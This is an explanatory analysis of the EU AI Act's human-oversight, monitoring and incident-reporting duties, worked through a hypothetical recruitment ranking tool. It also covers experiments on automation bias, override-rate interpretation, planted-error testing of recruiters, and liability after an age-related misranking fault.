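### What the provider builds and what the employer arranges

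Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The Act does not define "effectively". *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), suggests that oversight is effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. This is a workable definition, though the paper does not offer it as a legal interpretation.

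Article 14(4), as it stands in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
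- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

The provider can build human oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The ranking tool's override button is built in. Employers would implement a rule that recruiters must open at least ten low-ranked applications for every vacancy, and the instructions for use would have to describe that rule.

Article 26(2) requires the employer, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, observes that the overseer is usually someone the company already employed, and complains that nobody says how to do the job or how to enforce the duty. That is a little unfair to Article 14(4), but the Act sets no minimum qualification or maximum caseload, so an HR manager will not find a limit there on how many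 applications one recruiter can oversee.

Article 26(3) leaves employers free to organise their own staff when they implement the provider's measures. This is best read as letting them decide how, but not whether, to carry out those measures, since Article 26(1) requires them to follow the instructions for use.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to check every output, but it has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage against a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each of them would wrongly confirm 10% of false matches and they judge independently, only 1% of false matches get past both. If the second person sees the first one's verdict and goes along with it, the figure stays at 10%. People who work separately may still confuse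 the same two faces, so the true figure will usually lie between 1% and 10%. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 4, on AI literacy, covers staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure a "sufficient level" of literacy, as best they could. Since July 2026 they need only take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing a specific level for any individual. The European Parliament and Council explain that the old duty did not suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller ones. The change does not lower the standard for overseers, because Article 26(2) still requires them to have competence and training. An employer could satisfy Article 4 with an online course and still breach Article 26(2) if its recruiters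 cannot interpret a ranking.

### What the provider can check before the sale

The provider can test each of the five abilities in its conformity assessment, but only up to a point:

| Ability | What the provider can test | What depends on the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool | Whether test users know, after reading the instructions, which jobs the tool is for | Whether recruiters have time to read them |
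| Resist over-reliance | How many wrong rankings test users catch | Caseload, targets and deadlines |
| Interpret the output | Whether test users can explain a low score | Whether recruiters open the explanation |
| Override a ranking | Whether the button works and how many clicks it takes | How managers react to overrides |
| Stop the tool | Whether it halts without losing applications | Whether anyone can sort applications by hand |

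The Parliament Magazine opinion article *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued for making such tests compulsory. Article 9 arguably already requires providers to run them, because testing must ensure that a system complies with Section 2, which includes Article 14. The tests would need to check whether people notice when to press the override button, as well as whether the button works.

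User tests can also reveal design faults. The EDPS warns that a system may not pass difficult cases to a person unless its developers have built in a way to do so. If the ranking tool cannot read part of a CV, it could flag the application instead of ranking it low.

Volunteers in a user test know they are being watched, and they have no deadline for filling vacancies. A recruiter with 300 applications to review in four hours has 48 seconds for each. Spending three minutes on each would take 15 hours.

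Authority is just as hard to test in advance. According to the EDPS, operators may choose not to override a system for fear of the consequences if it later proves right. A recruiter who overrides the ranking and makes a bad hire can't blame the tool, as they could have if they had followed it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), which summarises guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, stresses that reviewers must be confident they won't be penalised for overriding.

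Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems to describe their oversight measures in a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. A private retailer that uses AI to hire shop staff has no such duty, so it may have no record of how much time its recruiters get for oversight unless the provider's instructions call for one.

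### When nobody uses a good control

Suppose the override button works, the instructions are clear and test users caught most of the wrong rankings, but nobody at one of the 12 employers has pressed the button in six months.

The employer, as the deployer, is more obviously at fault. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) compare the Act's division of duties with psychological research on the causes of automation bias. The provider controls some of these causes, such as interface design, while the deployer controls others, such as workload and the working environment. Yet the Act names automation bias only in the provider's duties. They argue that deployers must nonetheless make overseers aware of the bias to the extent that deployers control its causes. This seems right, because a recruiter with 48 seconds per application does not have the "necessary support" that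 Article 26(2) requires.

The provider may also be responsible. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat a mere notice, such as a sentence in the manual about over-reliance, as enough to meet their duty. They reject that reading because Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal standard, so a provider has to assess whether its measures work. The ranking tool's provider holds the log of recruiters' actions and can compare employers. If recruiters at 11 employers use the button and those at the twelfth never do, the cause is probably the workplace. If hardly anyone uses it at any employer, the provider should examine its own design.

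The provider cannot make an employer hire more recruiters, but it can set a maximum caseload in the instructions for use. It could also misuse the instructions by telling recruiters to read every application in full, knowing that none will, so that the employer is always at fault. Article 14(3) requires measures that are "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer", which gives an authority grounds to reject such an instruction.

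These provisions bind only the provider and the deployer, so the individual recruiter is not liable under them. It would be unreasonable to blame a recruiter for missing an error that the caseload made almost impossible to find.

A breach will be hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision can rarely demonstrate automation bias, because careful people also make mistakes. They expect courts to rely on experts who review working conditions, including the time stamps of decisions. Employers that keep good records will be easier to judge, whether those records help or hurt their case.

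### Experiments on whether people correct AI errors

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game about repaying money. The professionals earned more if they picked people who had performed well.

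About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "fair" one that did not. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had.

The professionals picked the applicant the AI preferred only about 55% of the time, even when it graded that applicant much higher. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, which discriminated in favour of men. Without AI, they favoured women somewhat. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Most participants would have earned more by always following either AI.

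So these overseers often disagreed with the AI, but not at the right moments, and its bias still affected their choices. The task gave them little chance to use their experience, since they saw each applicant as a short table of attributes and the "job" was arithmetic. They might do better with real CVs.

Participants in another experiment followed the AI far more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited from an online panel, across 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview, or 48 seconds per CV, the same as the busy recruiter above. Four of the five candidates were qualified, and about equally so. Two of these four were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic.

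For high-status jobs, participants chose mostly white candidates in 49% of scenarios without AI. That share rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. With more moderate bias, people's choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendations. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor quality followed them in some conditions.

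The two studies can be reconciled, because automation bias seems to depend heavily on the task and the incentives. Wilson and colleagues' participants had little reason to resist the AI's recommendations, because the candidates were equally qualified and a biased recommendation never led to a visibly worse choice. The professionals in the European study were paid for results, and the researchers had asked for their preferences beforehand. People did not reliably filter out the AI's bias in either study.

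Professional experience does not remove the problem. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience.

There is also little evidence that awareness is enough. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, taking a test of unconscious racial associations before seeing the CVs raised participants' selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The Parliament Magazine reports another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. A warning on the login page is therefore likely to have little effect on its own.

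### Where oversight helped

The best evidence in favour of human oversight comes from real recruitment. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled over 27 months. For each vacancy, an AI recommended 100 candidates from a CV database. Recruiters could review this list and then search for more candidates, or skip it and search themselves.

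The study divided the share of women in the database who made each list by the share of men who did. A ratio of 1 means women and men made the list at equal rates.

| How candidates got onto the list | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| The AI's top candidates, with no human review | 0.699 |
| Recruiters' picks from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Recruiters' own search, without the AI's list | 0.813 |
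| Recruiters' picks from the list plus their own search | 0.854 |

The combination did better than either the AI or the recruiters alone. Recruiters chose when to use the list, so the vacancies in the last two rows may differ in other ways. The study measured gender balance, not the quality of the candidates. Still, the recruiters were professionals doing their normal work, and they viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy to contact about 23 people.

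Within the combined approach, the best ratio, 0.876, came from candidates whom recruiters found by searching after reviewing the AI's list. Recruiters can only do this if they can see people the AI did not recommend. If recruiters using the ranking tool receive only the top 60 names, they can reject a weak applicant ranked too high, but cannot select a strong one ranked 200th.

Job applicants seem to care how human oversight is arranged. In the survey experiment *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), they preferred a process in which "AI suggests, human decides" to one in which AI screens applicants first. Their preference was as strong at a 30% error rate as at 10%.

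Data protection law can also treat a rejection that nobody reviewed as an automated decision. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), describes a hiring process that gives candidates colour-coded ratings. The manager may review some "amber" candidates but approves the rejection of "red" ones without reviewing them. The regulator classes those rejections as solely automated, even though a manager clicked the button. Its view concerns UK law, but that law derives from the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that even a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Employers should therefore not assume that a manager's final click prevents a rejection from counting as automated.

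### Why override rates are hard to interpret

The ranking tool's log shows how often recruiters override a ranking, so it is tempting to use that rate as a measure of oversight. Suppose three recruiters each check 1,000 rankings and override 20 of them, a rate of 2%:

| | Recruiter A | Recruiter B | Recruiter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rankings by the tool | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong rankings overridden | 20 | 16 | 1 |
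| Right rankings overridden | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| Wrong rankings after review | 0 | 28 | 58 |

The log records the same 2% override rate for three recruiters. Recruiter A has a good tool and catches all its errors. Recruiter B catches fewer than half of the errors but still improves the result. Recruiter C barely looks at the output, overrides it now and then, and introduces more errors than they correct.

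A rate of exactly zero over thousands of rankings is more informative, because even a good tool makes some mistakes. The UK guidance summarised by Data Protection Report recommends flagging reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. A high rate can also be a bad sign. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias can lead people to discount good recommendations, which harms the employer and possibly applicants' rights.

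Review times can reveal inadequate oversight but can't confirm that oversight works. If recruiters confirm 90% of rankings within five seconds, they cannot have read the applications. But if a ranking stays open for four minutes, the recruiter may have been studying it or doing something else.

The provider should also count overrides that move applicants up the list separately from those that move them down. If 380 of a month's 400 overrides were recruiters rejecting people near the top, the overrides would protect employers from bad hires but do almost nothing for good applicants near the bottom. Where the employer may lawfully break overrides down by age or gender, the results can show whether recruiters are correcting the tool's bias or adding their own. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals overrode the fair AI partly to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred.

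Overrides are easier to interpret when reviewers record their reasons. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit guidance, asks organisations to log when reviewers challenge a system and what they considered. But if recruiters must write a paragraph to disagree with the system and need only one click to agree, the form encourages them to agree. The tool could also ask for a short reason after a random sample of agreements.

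### Planting known errors

The provider and the employers can plant errors and count how many the recruiters catch. Airports do something similar by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. The ICO lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to test reviewers.

For the ranking tool, experts could prepare 40 fictitious applications with clearly wrong rankings and mix them into recruiters' normal work. If recruiters correct 26 of them, the estimated detection rate is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 78%. Someone who overrode 2% of rankings at random would catch about one of the 40. The test can therefore easily distinguish attentive recruiters from passive ones, though it measures the detection rate only roughly. The provider would need about 350 planted errors to narrow the margin to ±5 percentage points.

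The average detection rate can hide a weakness in catching one type of error. Suppose 20 of the planted errors placed weak applicants near the top of the list and 20 placed strong applicants near the bottom. If recruiters caught 19 of the first group and 7 of the second, the total would still be 26. But they would have caught 95% of the errors that could cost the employer money and 35% of those that could keep an applicant from getting a job.

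The test also needs correct rankings, because a recruiter who overrides everything would catch all 40 planted errors while making the rankings useless. At an error rate of 4%, 1,000 rankings include 40 wrong ones and 960 right ones. Recruiters who catch 65% of the errors leave 14. If they also override 1% of the right rankings, they add about 10 errors, for a total of 24. If they override 3%, they add about 29, and the total of 43 is worse than the original 40. Their review increases the total number of errors once they override more than about 2.7% of the right rankings.

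These results should be consistent with the live log. If the tool makes errors in 4% of its rankings and recruiters catch 65% of them, they would override at least 2.6% of all rankings. If the log shows only 2%, the planted errors may have been easier to spot than real ones, or the tool may be making fewer errors than the provider thinks. The gap could also be due to chance, since a detection rate of 50%, the bottom of the interval, would give an override rate of 2%.

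Planted errors are probably easier to spot than real ones, because experts have to choose cases with an undisputed answer, and many real disputes have none. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a system's provider adopts the four-fifths rule as its fairness threshold. An employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.75, below the rule's 0.8. The overseer may still judge the process fair, and should apply discrimination law rather than the provider's threshold. Planted cases cannot test whether that judgment is correct.

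### The ethics and law of testing recruiters

A planted error must never put a real applicant at risk. If the provider deliberately ranked a real person too low and the recruiter missed it, that person could miss out on a job because of a test. Fictitious applications avoid this, provided the software removes them before invitations go out and gives any shortlist places they took to real applicants. They should also be marked in the log so that they do not distort the tool's error rate or fairness measures.

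A secret test treats recruiters as suspects and, once they discover it, gives them a reason to distrust later instructions. The employer can announce that it plants errors without revealing which applications are fictitious. Recruiters may then become more careful, which would help while the tests continue, but the results would overstate how well recruiters perform without them.

Override rates, review times and test results for identifiable recruiters are personal data, so the GDPR limits their use, as it does for applicants' records. In Germany, for example, works councils also have a say in technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the employer uses AI to evaluate recruiters, that software may also be a high-risk system, because point 4 of Annex III covers monitoring and evaluating workers. The employer would then have to inform the recruiters and their representatives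 before using it. The Act's ban on emotion recognition at work would probably cover software that inferred boredom or frustration from recruiters' faces.

To learn whether the interface works, the provider usually needs only totals for each employer, not names. Individual results are also statistically weak. A recruiter who catches two of four planted errors could have a true detection rate from 15% to 85%, so it would be unfair to base a bonus or a dismissal on that result.

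Individual targets would also distort the measurement. If recruiters have to override 3% of rankings, they will override 3% whether or not those rankings are wrong. If they face punishment for missed errors, they may override anything doubtful. It makes more sense to use the results to change the interface, the training or the caseload.

Recruiters have asked for this kind of help. The Joint Research Centre's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), adds interviews and workshops to the experiment, in which participants wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also generally put their employer's priorities ahead of their own view of fairness, so an employer that wants recruiters to challenge unfair rankings has to tell them to do so.

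Gaudeul and colleagues recommend moving from relying on individual overseers to an organised system that also monitors outcomes. Their experiment did not test such a system, but the recommendation follows naturally from the results. A recruiter who sees 30 applications for one vacancy cannot detect that the tool misranks 15% of people with a gap in their work history, but the provider can detect this from its monthly samples.

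### Whether software can do the overseeing

Automated monitoring can support human oversight under Article 14 but cannot replace it, because the article requires that "natural persons" can oversee the system. Even if a provider relies only on built-in measures under Article 14(3), those measures must enable people to do what Article 14(4) describes. A built-in monitor that leaves nobody able to understand, override or stop the system does not meet the requirement.

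Software can help recruiters choose which rankings to check. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of the month's 20,000 rankings as doubtful, and these include 60% of the tool's 800 errors. Recruiters who catch 65% of the flagged errors would then correct 312 of them, or 39% of the total. At three minutes per ranking, this takes 50 hours a month, compared with 1,000 hours to check them all. It may well work better than a hurried check of every ranking, but the 320 unflagged errors would go uncorrected unless recruiters also check some unflagged applications. Planted errors should therefore appear among the unflagged applications too.

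Some systems act too fast for anyone to review individual outputs. Article 14(3) ties oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which leaves room for software to halt such a system within milliseconds while a person sets its limits, watches the overall results and decides whether to restart it. The automatic halt would be a safety measure, and the person would provide the oversight.

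It is harder to defend an arrangement in which a second AI reads each application and confirms the ranking, leaving the recruiter to click "approve". The EDPS notes that some authors call human decisions made under such influence "quasi-automation", and considers a decision effectively automated if the person accepts the output mainly because a system produced it. Recruiters may also set up this arrangement themselves. McClune recounts a report that several contractors who graded answers from OpenAI's models for the company lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A recruiter who pasted each application into a chatbot might score very well on planted errors without reading the applications, so the employer should also occasionally ask recruiters to explain a decision in their own words.

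## Responding when monitoring shows a problem

On Monday 5 June 2028, the ranking tool's monthly review raises an alarm about applicants aged 50 and over, who make up a fifth of all applicants. Experts reviewed 200 of their applications and judged 16 of the rankings wrong, a rate of 8%. In earlier months the rate for this group was about 4%, the same as for everyone else. The 12 employers, spread over three member states, are still using the tool.

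### Two days to check the alarm

The doubling could be due to chance. A tool with a true error rate of 4% produces 16 or more errors in 200 rankings only about 0.7% of the time. But a provider that checks ten groups this way every month has a 57% chance of seeing at least one such result in a year, even if its tool never gets worse.

The provider therefore draws a fresh sample of 400 applications from older applicants and gives them to reviewers who do not know about the alarm. The review takes 20 hours, at three minutes per application. By Wednesday 7 June the reviewers have judged 34 of the rankings wrong, or 8.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 12%. In 29 of the 34 cases, the tool placed the applicant too low. Chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the alarm. At this rate the tool misranks 340 older applicants a month instead of 160.

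In the meantime, the provider should stop deleting logs and keep an exact copy of the tool and its settings. It will need both to find the cause, and Article 21 lets an authority ask for the logs.

### When an alarm becomes a "reason to consider"

Under Article 20(1), a provider must act immediately once it considers, or has "reason to consider", that its system does not conform with the Act. The second phrase makes the test objective, so a provider cannot avoid the duty by not reading results that show a problem. The Act does not specify how strong the evidence must be.

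It makes more sense to read an alarm as obliging the provider to check quickly than as a "reason" in itself. The "reason" exists once the check confirms the alarm, or once a careful provider would have finished checking. For the ranking tool, that is 7 June. A provider that took six weeks to arrange a second sample would have had its reason long before the results came in. If every alarm counted as a reason, the provider would have to correct or withdraw a sound tool after each false one, and it would soon set its alarm levels so high that the alarms never went off. Requiring proof would let the provider keep collecting data while the tool misranked another 180 people a month. Less evidence should be needed as the possible harm rises, so one credible report that a medical device had missed a heart attack could be enough.

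It is harder to say which requirement the tool breaches, because its overall error rate is still within the declared limit of 5%:

0.20 × 8.5% + 0.80 × 4% = 4.9%

A doubled error rate for older applicants, mostly to their disadvantage, is hard to reconcile with Article 15, which requires consistent performance, or Article 9, which requires the provider to evaluate risks that monitoring reveals. The provider would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that the tool still does what the instructions for use promise. That argument would fail if the instructions give a separate figure of 4% for older applicants.

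### Correcting the tool and warning employers

On Thursday 8 June, engineers find the likely cause in the logs. In mid-May, the supplier of the language model that reads CVs reduced the amount of text the model processes. The tool now misses the earliest jobs on long CVs, and older applicants tend to have long CVs.

Article 20(1) lets the provider bring the tool into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". The quickest correction here is to return to the model version the provider assessed, if the supplier still offers it. Going back to that version should not require a new conformity assessment, whereas a newly written fix might, if it counts as a substantial modification. If the old version is no longer available, the provider could pass long CVs to recruiters unranked.

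Acting quickly can conflict with preserving evidence. After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it, but Article 73(6) bars it from altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidance on incidents, lists risky changes such as replacing the component involved, overwriting datasets or modifying log files. The rollback replaces such a component. Strictly, the ban applies to investigations, not corrections, but the provider can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of the faulty version and telling the authority before it makes the change.

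The provider must also inform the employers. This notice will normally give each employer reason to consider that using the tool as instructed may present a risk. Article 26(5) then requires the employer to suspend use and inform the authority and the provider or distributor. All 12 employers can therefore suspend the tool within hours of an honest notice. If the provider calls the fault "a minor parsing issue" to prevent that, an employer that relied on the notice would have a good claim against it later.

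Employers have to act on weaker evidence than the provider does. They must suspend use of the tool if its use "may result" in a risk, while Article 20(2) requires the provider to inform the authority only once the tool presents a risk and the provider becomes aware of it. The term "risk" comes from the EU's general law on product surveillance and covers potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. For example, a 4% error rate may be acceptable if it is spread evenly over all applicants, but twice that rate for older people probably is not.

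Article 26(5) refers to suspending "the use of that system", so the employer probably cannot suspend it only for older applicants. The article does not specify when the suspension ends. It would be sensible to end it once the provider has confirmed the rollback and tested the result, because the employer then no longer has reason to expect a risk. Until then, recruiters must sort all applications by hand, which takes about 1,000 hours a month.

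Neither Article 20 nor Article 73 requires anyone to tell the applicants. The provider could still help them by rerunning May's applications on the earlier model and sending each employer a list of the people whose position changed. Employers could then reconsider those people for any vacancy still open.

### Is it a serious incident?

The provider must report the problem under Article 73 if it is a "serious incident". Nobody has died, and no property or infrastructure has been damaged, so the only relevant part of the definition is Article 3(49)(c), which covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. EU law bans age discrimination in employment, including neutral practices that put older people at a particular disadvantage without good justification.

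The Commission had to issue guidance on serious-incident reports by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

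On several points, the draft would make the ranking tool's problem reportable:

- Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* notes that misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy can count as incidents or malfunctions.
- An AI output can cause harm through a later human decision, so a recruiter's final say does not rule out a report.
- One of the draft's own examples is a recruitment tool that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity.

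But the draft also sets a threshold that the Act does not contain. As Freshfields summarises it, only serious violations of fundamental rights that affect many people are reportable. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) likewise describes the test as large-scale, significant interference with rights under the EU Charter. Without a threshold, an authority might receive a report for every unfairly rejected applicant in Europe, but this one is legally doubtful. Article 3(49)(c) refers only to "the infringement of obligations", while the parts of the definition on health, infrastructure and property all contain the word "serious". Non-binding guidance cannot add a condition that the legislature left out. The draft also gives no number for "many", though a provider would struggle to justify not reporting 180 extra wrong rankings a month.

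DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that terms in the definition are vague or undefined. Clearer wording would not fully solve the problem for discrimination, because statistical harm does not look like an incident and has no obvious date. The supplier changed its model in mid-May, the first wrong ranking followed at an unknown time, the alarm came on 5 June and the confirmation on 7 June. The reporting deadline depends on when the provider becomes aware, so nobody has to date the incident itself.

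A disparity in a sample also lacks an identified victim. Of 340 older applicants misranked in a month, about 160 would have been misranked anyway, and the other 180 cannot be identified from the error rate alone. EU discrimination law does not always require an identified victim. In *Feryn* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer discriminated directly by publicly stating that it would not recruit people of a certain ethnic origin, even though no rejected applicant had come forward. A disparity in a sample is less clear-cut than a public statement, but rerunning the applications can identify the people affected.

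An infringement may also depend on a justification that the provider knows nothing about. An employer can defend a practice that disadvantages older people if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. An employer could hardly justify software that stops reading halfway through a CV, but other cases will be less clear, and no court will decide them before the 15-day reporting deadline. Under Article 73(2), a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link is enough to require a report, but the article does not address doubt about whether anyone's rights were infringed. The provider should report in these doubtful cases too, because the European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* describes the aim as an early warning system for "potentially harmful patterns", and a doubled error rate for one age group is such a pattern.

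Providers may hesitate to report a serious incident because doing so looks like an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat reports as admissions of wrongdoing for general-purpose AI models, which have their own reporting rule. The final guidance on high-risk systems should take the same position. Until it does, a provider can state in its report that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

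### Faults that start with someone else

In this example, the supplier of the language model caused the problem, but the provider still has to report it and correct the tool. If the supplier refuses to explain the change, the provider can rely only on the written agreement under Article 25(4). If an authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about a general-purpose model, it can ask the Commission's AI Office for that information under Article 75(3). The AI Office must then supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

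Suppose instead that 25 of the 34 errors came from two employers that had set the weight for recent experience to its maximum. If the provider's instructions allow that setting, the fault is in the tool and the other ten employers also need a warning. If the instructions forbid it, the two employers have breached Article 26(1). The provider may still have to report, because the draft guidance covers harm from reasonably foreseeable use as well as from the intended purpose. The provider should also ask why the software accepted a forbidden setting.

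### Deadlines and the events that start them

The table combines the duties in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the Act:

| Who | Event | Duty | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Has reason to consider the system non-compliant | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers | Immediately |
| Provider | Becomes aware that the system presents a risk | Investigate the causes and inform the authority | Immediately |
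| Deployer | Has reason to consider that use as instructed may present a risk | Inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use | Without undue delay |
| Deployer | Identifies a serious incident | Inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately |
| Provider | Establishes a link, or its reasonable likelihood, between the system and a serious incident | Report to the authority where the incident occurred | Immediately, and at most 15 days after becoming aware |
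| Provider | Suspects a link between the system and a death | Same | Immediately, and at most 10 days after becoming aware |
| Provider | Becomes aware of a widespread infringement, or of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Same | Immediately, and at most 2 days after becoming aware |
| Authority | Receives an incident report | Take appropriate measures | 7 days |

Under the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours for deployers. If the provider does not answer within that time, the deployer must take over the provider's reporting duties.

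If the provider became aware on 7 June, the ordinary deadline is Thursday 22 June, but the report is due on Friday 9 June if this is a "widespread infringement". That term includes a breach of EU law protecting individuals that has common features and that the same operator commits concurrently in at least three member states. The 12 employers operate in three. Each employer is arguably a separate operator, but the same software from the same provider misranks people in all three countries, which may be enough. The safe course is to send a short initial report by 9 June, since Article 73(5) allows an incomplete report with the rest to follow.

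The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, which leaves some doubt about whose knowledge counts. If an HR manager had noticed the pattern on 1 June and told nobody, a strict reading would put the deadline at 16 June, although the provider learned of the problem only on 7 June. The reference to the deployer more plausibly covers cases in which the deployer has to make the report. Freshfields describes the period as running from the provider's awareness. A contract that requires employers to pass such observations to the provider within a day removes most of the risk.

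Article 73 limits reporting to fundamental-rights incidents for medical devices and for Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

### What the authority can do

An authority that receives the report can demand documentation and logs under Article 21. Article 74(12) also gives it full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary. It can access the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and tests based on the provider's data and documents have proved insufficient. For the ranking tool, rerunning 400 applications would probably settle the matter without the source code. The general law on product surveillance also allows authorities to inspect without notice and to obtain products under a cover identity. For example, an inspector could pose as an employer to obtain the ranking tool.

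If the market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to consider that the tool presents a risk, Article 79 requires it to evaluate whether the tool complies with the whole Act. If fundamental rights are at risk, the authority must involve the bodies that protect them, such as a national equality body. Since the 2026 amendments, these bodies obtain the provider's documents through the authority. If the documents are not enough to establish an infringement, they can ask the authority to organise a technical test.

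If the authority finds non-compliance, it must give the provider at most 15 working days to take corrective action. If the provider does not comply, the authority can restrict, withdraw or recall the tool on its national market, and must notify the Commission and the other member states. The measure counts as justified if nobody objects within three months. If another authority objects, or the Commission considers the measure contrary to EU law, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide. The provider has to respect the measure in the meantime.

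### Why a provider might prefer not to look

Every step so far began with a sample that the provider chose to draw. A provider that had not divided its errors by age would have seen an overall rate of 4.9% and carried on. It would have had no notices to write, no suspended customers and no report that could help a claimant's lawyer. Burnat and Davidson's economic model predicts that providers will skip such checks when penalties depend on evidence coming to light.

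Civil liability adds to the concern, though less for recruitment than for other uses. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, holds manufacturers liable for defects in their products, including software and AI systems, without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include monitoring results. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective, though the manufacturer can rebut this.

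The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. A patient harmed by a diagnostic system can claim under it, but an applicant who lost a job because of a parsing error generally cannot.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence depends on what was discoverable, not on what the manufacturer knew. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by its own software updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. A recall or similar intervention counts in assessing whether a product was defective, but does not by itself create a presumption that it was.

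Rejected applicants have to rely mainly on discrimination law, and their claim is normally against the employer. If they establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. Those facts are hard to obtain. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what criteria, but that a court could take into account an employer's refusal to give any information. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, so access now depends largely on national procedure. Where that procedure allows broad disclosure, the provider's finding of 8.5% against 4% could be an applicant's best evidence. Article 78 obliges authorities to keep the provider's files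 confidential, but it does not stop a court from ordering the provider to disclose its own copies.

Other sectors have dealt with the same problem by protecting people who report. EU aviation law, for example, generally spares them punishment for unintentional breaches that become known only through their report, but the AI Act contains no such protection.

### The fine for not monitoring

A provider that never monitors its AI system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, even though Article 72 is not among the provisions that Article 99(4) lists for this fine. The list does include a provider's obligations under Article 16. Article 16(c) requires a quality management system that complies with Article 17, and Article 17(1)(h) requires that system to cover setting up, implementing and maintaining monitoring under Article 72. A provider that has a monitoring plan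 but does not carry it out therefore also breaches Article 17.

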